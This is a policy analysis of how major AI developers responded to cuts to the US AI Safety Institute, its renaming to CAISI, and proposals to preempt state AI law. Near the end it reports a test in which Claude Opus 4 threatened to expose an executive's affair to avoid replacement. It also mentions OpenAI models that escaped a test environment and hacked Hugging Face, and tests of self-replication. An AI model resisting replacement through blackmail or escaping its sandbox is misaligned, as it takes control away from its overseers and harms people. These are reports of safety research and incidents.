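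Anthropic used the new name without commenting on the change. In the same statement, it objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China and repeated its opposition to stopping states from regulating AI if the federal government failed to act. Since it was willing to criticize the administration on these subjects, it probably had no serious complaint about the center. The administration had done most of what Anthropic asked for in March, since the center was still in the Commerce Department and still testing models.

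Anthropic was disappointed that the plan did not do more on transparency. It wanted leading developers to be required to publish information about their safety tests and their models' capabilities. In March it had only suggested that the administration encourage companies to share more information. The July proposal was firmer, and it would have given the public some way to check on developers even if the center closed.

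Anthropic had also become more worried about its own models. When it released Claude Opus 4, it turned on stricter protections against using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution. The decision fits the trend Anthropic described in March, although Anthropic relied largely on its own judgment in both cases.

### Did Anthropic stand to gain?

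Jones pointed out in March that a rule on government testing "wouldn't change much for Anthropic", because the company had already let the US and UK governments test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A sceptic could add that keeping the institute would preserve the benefits to Anthropic that Reich described, and that companies without a testing agreement would have to catch up if testing later became compulsory. Anthropic also wanted NIST to develop the tests in partnership with developers, which would give companies a say in how the government judged them.

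In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was complaining mainly about state AI laws, but the same suspicion applies to Anthropic's request for an official tester.

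The sceptics are right that Anthropic gave up little by making the request, but they are less convincing about what it would have gained. Anthropic had asked that the government be able to test models and that any rule depend on what the evidence showed. The institute it wanted to preserve could not compel anyone, so other companies could have kept refusing to take part. OpenAI also had a testing agreement and would have shared any benefit.

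Anthropic also cited its own newest model as evidence of danger, which is an unusual way to seek an advantage. A sceptic might answer that describing a model as powerful enough to worry the government helps to advertise it.

Anthropic's interests and its stated concern about weapons both favored keeping the institute, so we can't tell from its submission which mattered more. Its motives also have little bearing on whether the government needed testers. Its opposition to preemption is better evidence of whether it would take a position that hurt it politically, because that opposition angered the White House. In May 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress against a bill to stop states regulating AI, and that administration staff had come to see the company as an obstacle. There is no comparable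 sign that supporting the institute hurt Anthropic politically.

### The institute's leaders and the companies that took them on

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic and wrote *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025) as its Head of Beneficial Deployments. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* dates her arrival to March 2025, the month after she left the institute. The date is plausible, but it comes from a gossip column that omitted her year at the institute. Albergotti's report confirms that Anthropic had hired her by 30 May. It is unclear whether she had started when the company sent its submission on 6 March.

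According to Anthropic, Kelly's team works on global health, life sciences, education and economic mobility, which have little to do with model testing or lobbying. Her move still raises a question about conflicts of interest because, as Insurance Journal noted, she had overseen the institute's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials who hope to work for a company may go easy on it, though there is no evidence that Kelly did.

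The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, to its board and to the committee responsible for safety and security across OpenAI. It described Christiano as still holding a post at the center, which tests OpenAI's models. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, called the appointment recent in mid-November 2026, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI reacted to the cuts of early 2025. Christiano has continued to criticize the industry, telling Patel, as a private citizen, that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

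Kelly is the only member of the institute's 2024 leadership team clearly known to have taken a staff job at a frontier developer, but her move was part of a wider pattern. The Revolving Door Project counted 22 former senior Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Two of those at OpenAI had worked in NIST's CHIPS Program Office, which the 2025 dismissals hit hardest. The group campaigns against such hiring and argues that companies use it to gain influence over regulation and contracts. In *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), it accepted that the administration's cuts may have pushed some career officials out.

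The hires show that developers valued people who knew how government worked, but they are not evidence that any company wanted the institute to survive or fail. Hiring the institute's former director could reflect respect for its work and still leave the government with less expertise.

Hiring Kelly did not help Anthropic with the new administration. One of Albergotti's sources said officials at a White House meeting had complained that the company employed her and other former Biden staff, although it also employed people who had worked for Republicans. By October, Amodei was citing the company's hiring of senior former Trump officials as a sign of good relations, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025).

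In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding. A department official said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the replacement on the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, presumably Anthropic.

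## OpenAI's proposal to redesign the institute and tie it to relief from state law

A week after Anthropic asked the White House to preserve the institute, OpenAI suggested redesigning it. Under its proposal, AI companies could choose to let the federal government test their models, and those that did would be exempt from some state laws. OpenAI thought the institute might run this arrangement but did not insist that it do so.

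Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made the proposal in the company's Action Plan submission of 13 March 2025. He put it under the heading of preemption, ahead of sections on export controls, copyright, data centers and the government's own use of AI. He proposed that the Commerce Department oversee a voluntary partnership with AI companies, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Lehane did not name the institute again in the 15 pages and, like Anthropic, did not mention the recent departures and dismissals. On its website, OpenAI (2025) summarized the voluntary partnership without naming the institute.

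### How the partnership would work

Lehane wanted the partnership to give AI companies a single "front door" to the federal government. A company worried that its model could help someone build a weapon might otherwise have to approach several agencies. The new office would bring together the government's experts on national security and economic competitiveness.

Testing would be optional for companies of every size. Participants could have their models tested at secure federal sites, and the government would learn about the models' risks and any abilities it might want to use. It would also compare American AI with rival countries' AI and check foreign models for back doors, hidden ways for an outsider to control a system. Lehane argued elsewhere in the submission that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. The office would also coordinate technical standards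 for testing frontier models and protecting them against national security risks.

The largest change from the institute's existing work was in what the companies would get for taking part:

- classified intelligence about threats such as cyberattacks, weapons development and Chinese economic espionage
- an easier route to government contracts, including national security work
- strong protection for any company information they shared
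- fewer barriers to their own work on national security
- protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security"

It is unclear how much state law OpenAI wanted to remove. Lehane first spoke of relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year, but the specific request covered only rules on the security of frontier models. Many of the bills had nothing to do with frontier model security. *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that the government relations firm MultiState.ai counted 893 AI bills a few days later, on subjects that included political deception, fake intimate images and searches for objectionable content in school libraries.

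The White House could not grant the exemption by itself because preemption would require an act of Congress, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who favored the proposal, explained in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that federal law overrides state law under the Constitution's supremacy clause, so Congress has to pass a law first. The administration could redesign the institute, share intelligence and ease contracting, but it could only ask Congress for the exemption, which OpenAI had put in the heading.

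### What a company would give and receive

Lehane cited SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as an example of a state rule that Congress should preempt. OpenAI therefore wanted protection from future bills like it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power.

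Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing power to train such a model. Before training began, SB 1047 would have required the company to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol and publish a version of it. Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

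The duties would have continued after release. From 2026 the company would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, and a senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have had to report any safety incident to California's attorney general within 72 hours, and it could not have punished employees who reported dangers. If it broke the law and someone was hurt, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power, or $20 million in this case. The limit for a later violation would have been 30 percent, or $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

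Under OpenAI's proposal, the same company could exempt itself from SB 1047 by volunteering the model for federal testing. It would not need to publish a protocol, pay for an audit or report incidents to California. It could still release the model if federal testers found something alarming, because Lehane did not propose letting them block a release. He also did not say how many models a company would have to share, how early, or whether it would lose its protection if it stopped cooperating. Congress could have settled these questions in a statute, but the proposal as written might have given a company a broad exemption in return for very little testing.

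The exchange had a safety argument in its favor. California would have relied mainly on the company's own assessment and on private auditors, whereas federal testers could check a model's answers against classified information about weapons. The exchange would also have given a company that had never let the government test its models a good reason to start. But it would have replaced duties that a state could enforce with tests that nobody could enforce, though the tests might be better.

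OpenAI would have given up very little, because it already had a testing agreement with the institute. It was asking for legal protection in return for testing it had already agreed to.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider the institute's guidance when carrying out their duties under the bill, and it would not have applied where federal law preempted it. A state law and a federal testing body could have worked together, with the institute writing guidance and California enforcing the duties.

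### Where the idea came from

In a Bloomberg interview republished by Insurance Journal, Lehane said the institute could be the main point of contact between companies and the federal government. He said part of a company's reason to cooperate should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", which he expected to be much worse than what the federal government could offer.

OpenAI had used the institute as an argument against state regulation before anyone threatened it. In a letter of 21 August 2024 opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) wrote that federal agencies, including the institute, were best placed to manage the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It warned that states would compete with those agencies for a small number of experts. It also noted that it had endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill to authorize the institute.

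According to NDTV, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that he too would prefer Congress to handle the matter, but that it had not and probably would not. He was right about the authorization bill, which lapsed a few months later.

In 2024 OpenAI argued that California should leave frontier models to the federal government. By March 2025 it wanted companies to earn an exemption from state law by working with the federal government. It had also stopped asking Congress to authorize the institute, although its footnote shows it knew the plan needed legislation.

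### Did the proposal defend the institute?

OpenAI arguably defended the institute by proposing work for it that the administration might want done. Republicans on Cruz's committee saw the institute as alarmist, and the White House had asked for ways to reduce the burden on companies. OpenAI proposed a body that would examine Chinese models, help American companies win contracts and spare them from state regulation. The testers would have stayed in the Commerce Department and kept most of their work. The center that Lutnick announced in June resembled this design, so the administration evidently found such a purpose acceptable, whether or not it took the idea from OpenAI.

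The proposal's wording is the main reason to doubt that OpenAI was defending the institute. Because the proposal said "perhaps", Lutnick could have closed the institute, opened a new office with the same duties and still given OpenAI everything it had requested. Anthropic had asked for the institute by name, while OpenAI did not ask for it to keep its staff or get more money. OpenAI's firmest request was for relief from state law.

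Critics also objected that OpenAI offered little to replace the state laws. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research group, told Nguyen that the preemption proposal "confuses me a little bit". Congress normally overrides state laws when it has its own rules to replace them, and OpenAI had not proposed any. Fortune (2025) contrasted the request with the many earlier calls for AI regulation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Roberts was less troubled, because he thought that 50 sets of safety standards would raise costs and slow investment. He thought Congress might reasonably stop states from regulating frontier models even if it set no standards itself, but he expected difficulty in deciding which laws to preempt, and even in defining AI.

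The submission reads more like a case for preemption than a defense of the institute. But the institute's weakness did not help that case, so it would be unfair to accuse OpenAI of exploiting it. OpenAI was arguing that the federal government could test models better than any state, and few legislators would have believed this if the government had just lost its testers. OpenAI therefore had a selfish reason to want a capable federal testing office, though not necessarily the existing institute.

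### The letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI next sought the exemption from California. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on 11 August 2025 to treat some developers as already complying with the state's rules on frontier models. A developer would qualify by making a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or by signing the European Union's code of practice for AI. California could do this without waiting for Congress.

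The two routes were far from equal. Lehane wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, but he did not claim the same for an agreement with CAISI. He defended the federal route by saying that federal testers had expertise and sensitive information that states lacked. That is a good reason to value their tests, but it doesn't explain why a company that took part should be exempt from publishing its safety plans or reporting accidents. OpenAI qualified under both routes because it had a federal agreement and had just announced that it would sign the European code.

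*The Safe Harbor Trap*, published in the Substack newsletter nomadsvagabonds, called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies would choose the rules that suited them best. OpenAI presented the request as a way to avoid duplication. OpenAI (2025) also urged California to exempt small developers, because large firms could absorb compliance costs and startups often could not.

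OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, a narrower law than SB 1047, but Newsom signed it in September. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the law requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

### A stronger request in October 2025

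On 27 October 2025, Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House science office again, mostly about electricity for data centers. He also renewed his proposal for relief from state law, saying that Congress should preempt state laws on frontier model "security and safety" for companies that partnered with CAISI. This was slightly broader than his March proposal, where he had written only "security".

This time he clearly supported the center. He asked the administration to give it all the staff and technical equipment it needed to become a "lasting federal center of excellence". He wanted it to publish comparisons of foreign AI systems and report each year on its tests, and he wanted the data companies gave it to be exempt from freedom of information requests. OpenAI had asked for none of this for the institute in March. The request was also easier to make by October, because the administration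 had renamed the center and given it a role in the Action Plan.

In a footnote from March, OpenAI had said that only Congress could preempt state AI laws. On 8 December Trump announced that he would sign an executive order to preempt them. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) predicted that opponents would quote the footnote in court because it came from a company that stood to benefit from preemption. The footnote could embarrass OpenAI, but a judge would decide the constitutional question without regard to OpenAI's earlier view.

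### From optional to compulsory testing in 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed new terms for exchanging federal oversight for relief from state law. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asked Congress to authorize and fund CAISI as a permanent institution and, once CAISI had enough capacity, to require the most capable models to undergo its tests before public release. Developers would also have to undergo yearly audits, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. With those federal rules in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks.

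In 2025 OpenAI had wanted companies that volunteered to be rewarded with preemption of state law and given liability protection. Now it wanted to replace state duties with a single federal set based on SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois, an approach it called "reverse federalism". It also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability. These changes answered much of the objection that OpenAI offered nothing in place of state law. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes Ball as saying the plan "seems reasonable". Ball also liked the idea of a civilian agency doing the testing.

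The center would still be unable to block a release. It would have a deadline for each test, and if it missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that this would make the requirement only as strong as the center's capacity. It also worried that the country could end up with no working rules at either level, because Congress could preempt state laws at once, but the center would need years to develop tests for some of the risks and to certify outside assessors. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

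Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had drafted a similar proposal, the Great American AI Act, which combined a voluntary federal testing program with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the draft "a productive step forward" and said any federal law should consider CAISI's role at the center of testing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

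OpenAI's position on state regulation had become less clear by then. In August 2026, a month after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for dangerous behavior during training and to improve their cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but would burden smaller competitors. OpenAI had raised the same concern a year earlier, when it was trying to limit California's rules.

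OpenAI had asked for more state regulation, so escaping it cannot have been the company's only aim. But OpenAI still wanted preemption, and its president was helping to fund a political group that campaigned for it, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. By October, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

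## How Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI dealt with the threat to the institute

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Google asked the government to keep testing advanced AI models but did not mention the institute that ran the tests. Microsoft and Amazon also backed parts of the institute's work, apparently without naming it. Meta used most of its submission to defend AI models that anyone can download. xAI does not seem to have made a submission, and its owner, Elon Musk, led the team that was cutting federal jobs.

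None of these five developers had an announced testing agreement with the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they are the only two known to have named it in their Action Plan submissions.

### Google's case for government testing

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is a 12-page submission dated 13 March, the same day as OpenAI's. Most of it concerns energy, export controls, copyright, patents and government contracts. Towards the end, Google encouraged the Commerce Department, and NIST in particular, to continue its "critical frontier security work". It argued that the government should be able to test the most capable models in areas where officials had expertise that companies lacked, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It suggested four tasks that Commerce and NIST could lead:

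- creating voluntary tests for major AI risks
- writing guidelines on security and on "responsible scaling", which means strengthening a model's safeguards as it becomes more capable
- researching safety benchmarks and protections, such as ways to stop people tampering with a model
- helping to build a private industry of AI evaluators

The first three are close to Kelly's 2024 division of the institute's work into testing, guidance and research, so an official who knew NIST would have recognized the institute from the description. But, as with the 10 March letter, Lutnick could have granted all of this and still closed the institute.

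Google also wanted other countries to accept the results of American tests, an arrangement it called "home government" testing. If Google built a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, American officials would test it, and any government with a reciprocal agreement would let Google offer the model in its country without testing it again. Google worried that foreign governments would each demand their own tests before a release, partly to protect their own companies.

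This gave Google a commercial reason to want a strong American testing body, since foreign governments were unlikely to rely on tests from an agency that had lost its testers. Google did not mention the institute's staff, though it could have used this argument to defend them, and the argument would have suited an administration that wanted to help American companies sell abroad.

Google asked for adequate resources for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, and for continued staffing of the department's board that reviews disputed patents. It made no similar request for NIST, also part of the department, which had dismissed 73 people ten days earlier. So Google asked Lutnick's department to keep its staff only in offices where a shortage would cause the company more immediate trouble.

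Google complained that policymakers had for too long given "disproportionate attention" to AI's risks. It did not ask for compulsory tests, and it opposed government checkpoints on the development of models. Like OpenAI, it wanted relief from state laws on frontier models, but it did not offer testing in exchange.

Few people outside the government would have noticed Google's support for testing. Google's blog summary mentioned the Commerce Department's role in setting international standards, but not NIST. Meyer (2025) compared the proposals from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, and credited only Anthropic with wanting a strong role for NIST and the institute.

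### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft had not yet released its full submission when Meyer made that comparison on 17 March. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* reported, from a summary of it, that Microsoft called for support for NIST. Microsoft also supported bills such as the CREATE AI Act, which would give the National AI Research Resource a basis in law. Support for NIST might have included the institute, but it could equally have meant NIST's laboratories or its cybersecurity work.

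The government published the responses on 24 April, and later accounts of Microsoft's response add little about NIST. *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, from the business news site PYMNTS, listed Microsoft's requests for electricity, public data, worker training and laws against deepfake fraud. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, reported that Microsoft favored voluntary, industry-led standards. Neither mentioned the institute in connection with Microsoft, although such short summaries could have left out a passing reference.

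Microsoft had another opportunity to support the institute on 8 May, when its president, Brad Smith, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had blocked the bill to authorize the institute. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked Congress for faster building permits, more electricians and more money for basic research at the National Science Foundation. He mentioned neither NIST nor the institute.

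The omission is not very surprising, because the hearing was about computing and innovation. But Smith also told the senators that other countries would use American AI only if they could trust it. By signing the July 2024 letter to Congress, Microsoft had endorsed the argument that voluntary standards from the institute would help build trust. In May 2025 Smith spoke of American companies' responsibility to earn that trust, but did not suggest that a government tester could help.

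Amazon was more specific about testing. According to Dinesh, it asked the federal government to help "advance the science behind capability evaluations" for national security risks. That work was a central part of the institute's job. Amazon also wanted federal preemption of what it called a patchwork of state laws.

Dinesh compared Amazon's submission with a passage of the July Action Plan about NIST and the renamed center. He did not report that Amazon named the institute or NIST, though he would have had good reason to if it had. PYMNTS covered Amazon's views on energy, training, international standards and government use of AI, and did not mention the institute either.

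Dinesh thought that Amazon and Anthropic had influenced the Action Plan's section on testing. He argued that the similarities between their comments and the plan were no coincidence, because the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when agencies write binding rules, and the Action Plan was not a binding rule. Google had also asked for government testing, and by July Lutnick had already announced that the center would do it. Amazon's request probably did no harm, but it is hard to credit with saving the institute's work.

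### Meta's defense of open models

Meta worried less about losing government testers than about new restrictions on its models. It released its Llama models for anyone to download and adapt, and wanted to keep doing so. The technology newsletter Platformer obtained the company's submission. Its article *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta spent most of the submission arguing for such models. Meta warned that export controls on them would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard for the rest of the world to build on.

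Meta also asked for an executive order declaring that companies could train AI on copyrighted data, and for easier data center permits. Platformer found that the word "safety" did not appear in the submission, so Meta cannot have used the AI Safety Institute's full name. The published accounts of the submission don't mention NIST.

A year earlier, Meta had been more interested in NIST. Meta (2024) told another Commerce Department agency, which was studying open models, that the government should continue its work through NIST and the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House. It then signed both 2024 letters asking Congress to authorize the institute.

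Meta may have had less use for the institute than its competitors did. The government can download an open model and test it without the developer's help, so a testing agreement matters mainly before release. Early tests also posed a particular risk to Meta. If officials found that a model could help someone build a weapon, they would have evidence for restricting its release, and Meta could not recall an open model once people had copied it. Meta did not give these reasons, and its support for the institute in 2024 suggests it did not then see testing as a serious threat. The administration later pressed the company to submit its models for voluntary review, according to The San Juan Daily Star's *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

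### What six developers said together

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also responded through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they support that develops shared practices for managing the most serious AI risks. Its *FMF Response* (2025), submitted on 14 March, is the closest thing to a joint statement by the big developers during the threatened cuts. The forum's six members were the same companies that had signed the October 2024 letter.

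The Forum wanted the government to continue supporting voluntary tests by government experts before and after a model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to testing with the institute at both stages. The Forum said the government had knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear threats that nobody outside it had. It also asked for more investment in the science of measuring AI, which it said NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories were well placed to improve.

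The Forum did not name the US institute, but it urged the administration to work more closely with "the U.K. AI Security Institute" and similar bodies, and said that engaging with foreign institutes would be essential for international trust. Britain had changed "safety" to "security" in its institute's name a month earlier, which may have made the institute easier to mention.

The Forum also proposed setting up sites to test models at Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department lab. The administration could have met most of the Forum's requests without the institute by moving all the testing to Sandia.

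The Forum almost certainly knew of the institute, since two of its six members named it in their own submissions. The other four may not have wanted to name it, or the Forum's staff may have thought that "NIST" would be better received. The six companies had asked Congress in October to fund the institute, but in March the Forum asked the White House only to continue the kind of work the institute did.

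### TechNet's preference for companies with testing agreements

TechNet (2025) sent its submission on 11 March, the day after it joined seven other groups in writing to Lutnick. It praised NIST's framework for managing AI risk and asked for "robust funding" for the agency's laboratories, but did not name the institute. None of the individual developers is known to have requested such funding.

But TechNet did want to reward companies for working with the institute. It proposed that the government favor contractors with existing agreements for outside testing of national security risks. The two announced agreements of this kind were the institute's with OpenAI and Anthropic, both TechNet members. The proposal would have helped companies with such an agreement win government business and given other developers a reason to sign one.

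TechNet also suggested that companies and the government share information about national security threats in return for federal rules that would override restrictive state laws. Lehane proposed a similar exchange on OpenAI's behalf two days later. It is unclear whether TechNet got the idea from OpenAI, which is a member, or OpenAI got it from TechNet. Only OpenAI suggested that the institute might run the partnership.

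TechNet wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". If NIST lost the staff to write those standards, states might have had to wait indefinitely. The laboratory funding TechNet requested would have reduced this risk, but TechNet proposed no deadline for ending the moratorium.

BSA, a software association whose members included Microsoft and OpenAI, was equally indirect in a later submission on the government's research plans. On 22 May, it recommended "maintaining a group of personnel focused on advancing AI science" (BSA, 2025), a description that fitted the institute's staff well. BSA had signed both 2024 letters in support of the institute.

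### Why the companies may have avoided the name

The new administration disliked the word "safety", which was in the institute's name, so a company that wanted the institute's testing to continue had good reason to call it security work. Platformer found that Google and OpenAI each used "safety" once in their submissions, Google to describe benchmarks and OpenAI in the institute's name. Google opened its submission by quoting Vance's Paris speech on the need to "catch lightning in a bottle", but left out his jibe about safety.

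Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, found a similar pattern across the technology industry. They used AI to classify the 10,068 published responses and closely read 45 of them, including those from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. They concluded that advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from the industry's responses, with Anthropic a notable exception.

Their method may understate support for the institute's work, because they treated "safety advocates" and "national security hawks" as different groups. A company that wanted the government to test whether models could help people make biological weapons, and justified this on national security grounds, could easily be classed as a hawk. Google's submission hardly used the word "safety", but it asked for much of what the institute did.

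Fear of the word "safety" cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic and OpenAI used the institute's full name with no sign that either suffered for it. Their testing agreements probably made a difference, since they were asking the White House to keep or redesign an office they already worked with. Google, Microsoft and Amazon dealt with NIST on many subjects and had less reason to single out one small part of it.

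### xAI and Elon Musk's two roles

xAI had kept its distance from the institute before Musk had any role in the government. It had not joined the institute's consortium or signed either of the 2024 letters, and it was the only frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum.

There is no sign that xAI responded to the White House's request for ideas. It is not among the seven companies that Dinesh names as having responded, or among those whose responses Carvão and colleagues read closely. Carvão and colleagues also note that Musk's car company Tesla did not respond. Neither list covers every company, so xAI could have sent a response that attracted no attention. But Google's and OpenAI's submissions received wide coverage, and one from Musk's AI company would probably have been news too.

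Musk's position gave him a conflict of interest, whatever his intentions. He owned a company whose models the institute might want to test, and he led a team that could influence whether the institute's staff kept their jobs. The institute also worked with two of xAI's main competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. If it had closed, they could no longer have said that the US government was testing their models, an advantage they had over xAI.

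This does not show that Musk wanted to close the institute, or that he used his position to help xAI. His team was cutting probationary staff across the government, not only at the institute. xAI also had little oversight to escape, since the institute could not make it hand over a model. Meyer quoted three heads of advocacy groups in February, and none of them accused Musk of acting for xAI's benefit.

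The institute probably lost nobody in the March dismissals, which also gives little support to the suspicion. But this does not clear Musk, because Republican senators had privately resisted the cuts to NIST and may have protected the institute. In 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made testing agreements with the renamed center, so xAI's earlier absence did not reflect a permanent objection to government testing.

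## Reactions to the June 2025 renaming and narrower mandate

When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute on 3 June 2025, he kept its voluntary agreements and most of its testing work but gave it new duties concerning foreign AI. Anthropic, which approved of the change, is the only frontier developer known to have commented on it publicly in the following weeks. Trade associations whose members included several other frontier developers also welcomed it.

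### What Lutnick announced

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center:

- write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
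- assess what American and rival countries' AI can do, how widely people are adopting foreign AI, and how the international competition stands
- look for security flaws, back doors and "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' systems
- develop and run tests with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help the United States dominate international AI standards

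The institute's main work was already guidelines, voluntary agreements and tests. Under Biden, it had also set up the TRAINS Taskforce for joint testing with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and others. The center kept and enlarged the taskforce, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Lutnick also made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. The institute had arguably already filled that role for OpenAI and Anthropic, but now the role was official and open to every developer.

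The main additions to the mandate were duties concerning other countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) recalls that under Biden, the institute had talked to allied governments about creating a level playing field for companies that operate globally. Lutnick wanted the center to argue against those governments' rules when they burdened American companies. Testing offices do not usually have this job, and it could conflict with their testing role because foreign regulators may be less willing to trust test results from a body also instructed to resist foreign regulation.

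Lutnick did not announce that the center would stop doing anything, so it is harder to tell what it lost. The word "safety" appears in the statement only in the institute's old name. According to the statement, the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Reich's account of the institute's tests had also included nuclear weapons and whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help, but the statement mentions neither. It also doesn't mention the labeling of AI-generated content, which, according to Nextgov, Kelly had described in March 2024 as a focus of the institute.

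The words "such as" left the center free to test for other dangers. "Demonstrable" was more restrictive, since it could rule out dangers that nobody had yet seen in practice. But it could also just mean that the center should be able to show a risk by experiment, as testers do anyway. The department's press office did not immediately answer when CIO Dive asked how the new body would differ from the old one.

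Lutnick's comments were more hostile than the list of tasks. He complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidance had been voluntary, so the change gave companies no new legal freedom.

Axios reported in late May that the draft name was the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, which kept the word "safety". It is not known why the administration then chose a different name. The center has since been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the mandate on its NIST page is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

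### What the developers said

Three weeks after the announcement, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, discussed the new center in testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Clark (2025) wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that Anthropic was "heartened" that the center would continue to make voluntary agreements and lead tests for national security risks, including tests of Chinese models. He also reassured the committee that the agreements did not restrain companies. He said Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its models and had released some of the world's most capable ones while the government tested them.

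Clark had new evidence in favor of testing foreign models. DeepSeek had updated R1 in late May, and Anthropic asked the new version 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. It refused four of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The updated R1 was about six months behind the best American models on most of Anthropic's tests, although it had scored nearly as well as they did on some public tests. Clark concluded that the government needed its own unpublished tests, because a developer can tune a model to do well on public ones.

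Clark also wanted the center to test for "further afield risks," which Lutnick had left out, as well as national security ones. He described an experiment with Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. The company's researchers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional business and gave it emails implying that the business would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Clark said that models from every major AI lab behaved similarly in such tests, though nobody had seen the behavior in ordinary use.

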